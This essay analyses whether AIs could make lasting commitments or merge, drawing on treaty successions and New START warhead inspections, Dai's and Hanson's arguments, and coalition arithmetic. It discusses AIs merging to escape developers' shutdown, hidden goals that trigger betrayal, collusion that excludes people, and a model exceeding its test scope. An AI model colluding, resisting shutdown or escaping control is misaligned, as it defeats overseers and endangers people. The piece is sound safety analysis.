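A king could promise peace for as long as he ruled, but his heir might want something else. If each new ruler had an 80 percent chance of keeping a treaty, its chance of surviving five successions would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An AI might avoid this problem by running indefinitely or by building a successor with exactly the same goals.

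A developer can retrain an AI after it makes a promise, and developers retrain their models much more often than kingdoms change rulers. Even if each update had a 99 percent chance of leaving the promise intact, it would survive 100 updates only about 37 percent of the time. A partner would have to inspect the AI again after every update or get a promise from the developer too. Companies change their leaders and plans, so the developer's promise would have much the same weakness as a king's.

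Joint construction helps only if neither developer can alter the successor afterwards.

### Counting warheads

Governments also use verification. New START, a US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012).

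The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains how inspectors counted warheads. The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then chose one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they return through the atmosphere. Each shell can hold only one warhead. The hosts could cover the shells to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

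Repeated inspections make this kind of sampling effective. Suppose one side had secretly put extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles. Ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have a 40 percent chance of catching at least one, and 50 inspections over five years would have a 92 percent chance. A single extra warhead might escape notice, but it would hardly affect the balance of power. To gain a serious advantage, a side would have to overload many missiles, which would increase its risk of discovery.

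Large numbers don't give the same protection against a hidden goal, because one rule in a network could decide whether an AI betrays its partner, and that rule might have no visible effect until the merger was complete. The two governments could also settle awkward questions by agreeing on an arbitrary figure. Bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Two AIs could not resolve their doubts about each other's goals this way.

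New START also shows that successful inspections may reveal little about the future. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) records 328 inspections by February 2023, none after March 2020, when both sides agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of a new inspection, and the next day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

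Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one fewer than the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States could not confirm without inspections that Russia had complied throughout that year, but thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding some of its own data, since no court could force Russia to admit inspectors.

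The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed that both countries keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), no negotiations on a new agreement had begun.

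Inspectors could verify how many warheads a missile carried on the day they inspected it. To verify a commitment, they would have had to inspect whatever would determine whether Russia complied in later years, including Putin's mind. An AI's network can at least be examined in ways that a president's brain cannot.

But the two governments needed less certainty than merging AIs would. Each kept weapons and could withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice. If Russia had cheated, the other government would still have had nuclear weapons, whereas an AI that discovered a betrayal after a merger might have no means of fighting back.

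### AIs that answer to people

A king could usually make a treaty on behalf of his kingdom, but today's AI systems belong to companies. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to take over the world. Such AIs might try to escape or seek legal freedom, because people could modify them or shut them down at any time. If two of them agreed to merge without permission, they would be like provincial governors who united their provinces without their kings' consent. Either company could end the merger by modifying its AI or shutting it down, just as either king could end the union by dismissing his governor.

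#### Merging and human shutdown

Dai's argument in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concerns an AI that accepts human control. Suppose one AI lets its developer shut it down, another does not, and the two merge into a single successor. If the successor accepts shutdown, the second AI has put everything it owns under the control of people it does not obey. If the successor refuses, the first AI has used the merger to escape from its developer, which an AI that truly accepted human control would not do.

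A weighted average of goals can settle a dispute between an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, but it does not settle a dispute over human control. In the earlier bargaining example, the weaker AI could accept at most a 1 in 4 risk of losing everything. If that AI rejects human control and a shutdown would leave it with nothing, the risk of shutdown counts towards that limit.

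Two AIs that both accept shutdown may have trouble merging if they answer to different people. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to stop their merged successor in a given year. If either can stop it alone, the chance of a shutdown is 19 percent. If both have to agree, the chance is 1 percent, but each developer has lost the power to stop its own AI. The developers could negotiate an arrangement between these two, but it would be an agreement between companies, with the usual enforcement problems.

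Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Developers have so far put more weight on control. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to prioritize safety when their aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic wants this oversight because the models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model that merged into a successor beyond Anthropic's reach would undermine that oversight.

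Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. The code bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The rule against hiding reasoning could help people notice two models planning a merger. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

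These documents set out what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its test in July even though Anthropic had published its constitution six months earlier.

If every leading developer kept its AIs under human control, an AI that accepted shutdown would face no rivals that could merge freely. The disadvantage Dai describes would arise once one developer dropped the requirement or one powerful AI escaped human control. Developers therefore face a commitment problem of their own, even if they all prefer to keep control.

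### Whether AIs would still need law

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs share their laws. *Prefer Law To Values* compares planning for a future among highly capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect property. Under a shared law, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they did not understand.

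In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that large-scale peace owes little to empathy or similarity and much more to ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts. His evidence is that people already live at peace with strangers. He recommends that people and AIs use the same institutions and live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

A powerful AI would also need a reason to keep obeying a law that protected weaker people. *Chalmers Reply #2* suggests that AIs would hesitate to break people's retirement contracts because this might weaken contract law in general, which larger social orders depend on. Hanson thinks that entrenching such contracts would be much easier than proving that every future AI will have good values.

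Dai challenges that reason, arguing that if AIs merged, they would no longer need contracts with one another, so they could break their contracts with people without endangering anything they relied on. If they merged into several rival blocs, the blocs would still need some law between them, but it might not have to cover people.

AIs could also harm people without breaking the law. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* pointed out that a little hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings, and imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes machines. Hanson himself had noted that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law that protects those already there.

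A different legal proposal would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Its supporters argue that without such rights, people and AIs face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other.

Hanson also doubts that AIs would merge on the scale Dai expects. A discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes him calling it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally join into one system and so defeat the checks of competition. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences with different goals to cooperate, but thinks people could not take part because they could not reason reliably about the AIs' code.

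Others expect coordination to improve gradually. One participant in a later online discussion argued that people will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, and that power would then concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. The participant added that law would remain useful even to the strongest AIs, since working within it usually takes fewer resources than war. Another participant replied that gradual improvement could still end with the AIs acting as one.

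Gradual progress in reading other AIs may also have sudden effects, as in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, where cooperation had an abrupt threshold. Their model is too simple to predict when real AIs would reach such a threshold, but it shows that behaviour can change without a long warning even when an ability grows steadily.

### Where the comparison holds

Even if AIs could inspect each other perfectly, they would still face the political problem of how to divide the gains. A participant in another discussion thought that enforcement would be easy enough for AIs but that bargaining would stay hard, and that distinguishing it from extortion would be especially hard. For example, an AI could build a weapon whose only use was to damage its partner, then demand a larger share of the merged goal for not using it. Inspection would reveal the weapon, but the partner would still have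 to choose between giving in, which rewards building such weapons, and refusing, which risks the damage.

Merging AIs, like rival states, would also need to guard against a stronger partner. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, so that neither country could keep a large reserve and quickly expand its forces by breaking the treaty. Two AIs that handed over their resources in stages would need similar limits on idle computers and factories. Otherwise, one could match its partner's transfers and still be much stronger if the deal collapsed.

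Agreements between two parties also affect those outside them. The US government said in 2023 that the arms limits it could agree to with Russia would depend on how many weapons China built. With three or more AIs, each would have to worry about being left out.

Suppose three AIs hold 40, 35 and 20 percent of the world's power, people hold the other 5 percent, and any group with more than half can take everything without loss. If the AIs plan to share equally, two of them can exclude the third and take half each. The excluded AI can then offer one of the pair 60 percent to change sides. No division is stable, because some pair can always do better by leaving the third out.

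Coalitions of AIs, like those of human politicians, can keep breaking up and re-forming as members accept better offers. Verified commitments could end this cycle, since the first two AIs to bind themselves could no longer leave. Each AI would then have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before inspecting its partner properly.

In this example, people's 5 percent share of power would not protect them, because any two AIs have a majority without people and no single AI can reach one with their help. People would have some bargaining power if they could inflict heavy losses in a war.

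A commenter on Dai's 2019 post drew a comparison with European colonialism. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas more or less peacefully. The commenter imagined a Native American thinker making the disastrous mistake of predicting that the laws Europeans used to keep the peace among themselves would protect Native Americans too. In the same way, AIs with different designs, goals and owners might compete fiercely and still reach a deal that excluded people.

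The analogy shows that such an outcome would not require a merger, or even much trust. It is weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is, since it compares AIs with one group of states that had a large military advantage. Hanson's advice to mix people and AIs is meant to prevent this kind of division. It would work best where people's support could decide a contest. If there were only two AIs, with 48 and 47 percent of the power, either could gain a majority by siding with people, unless the two AIs merged first.
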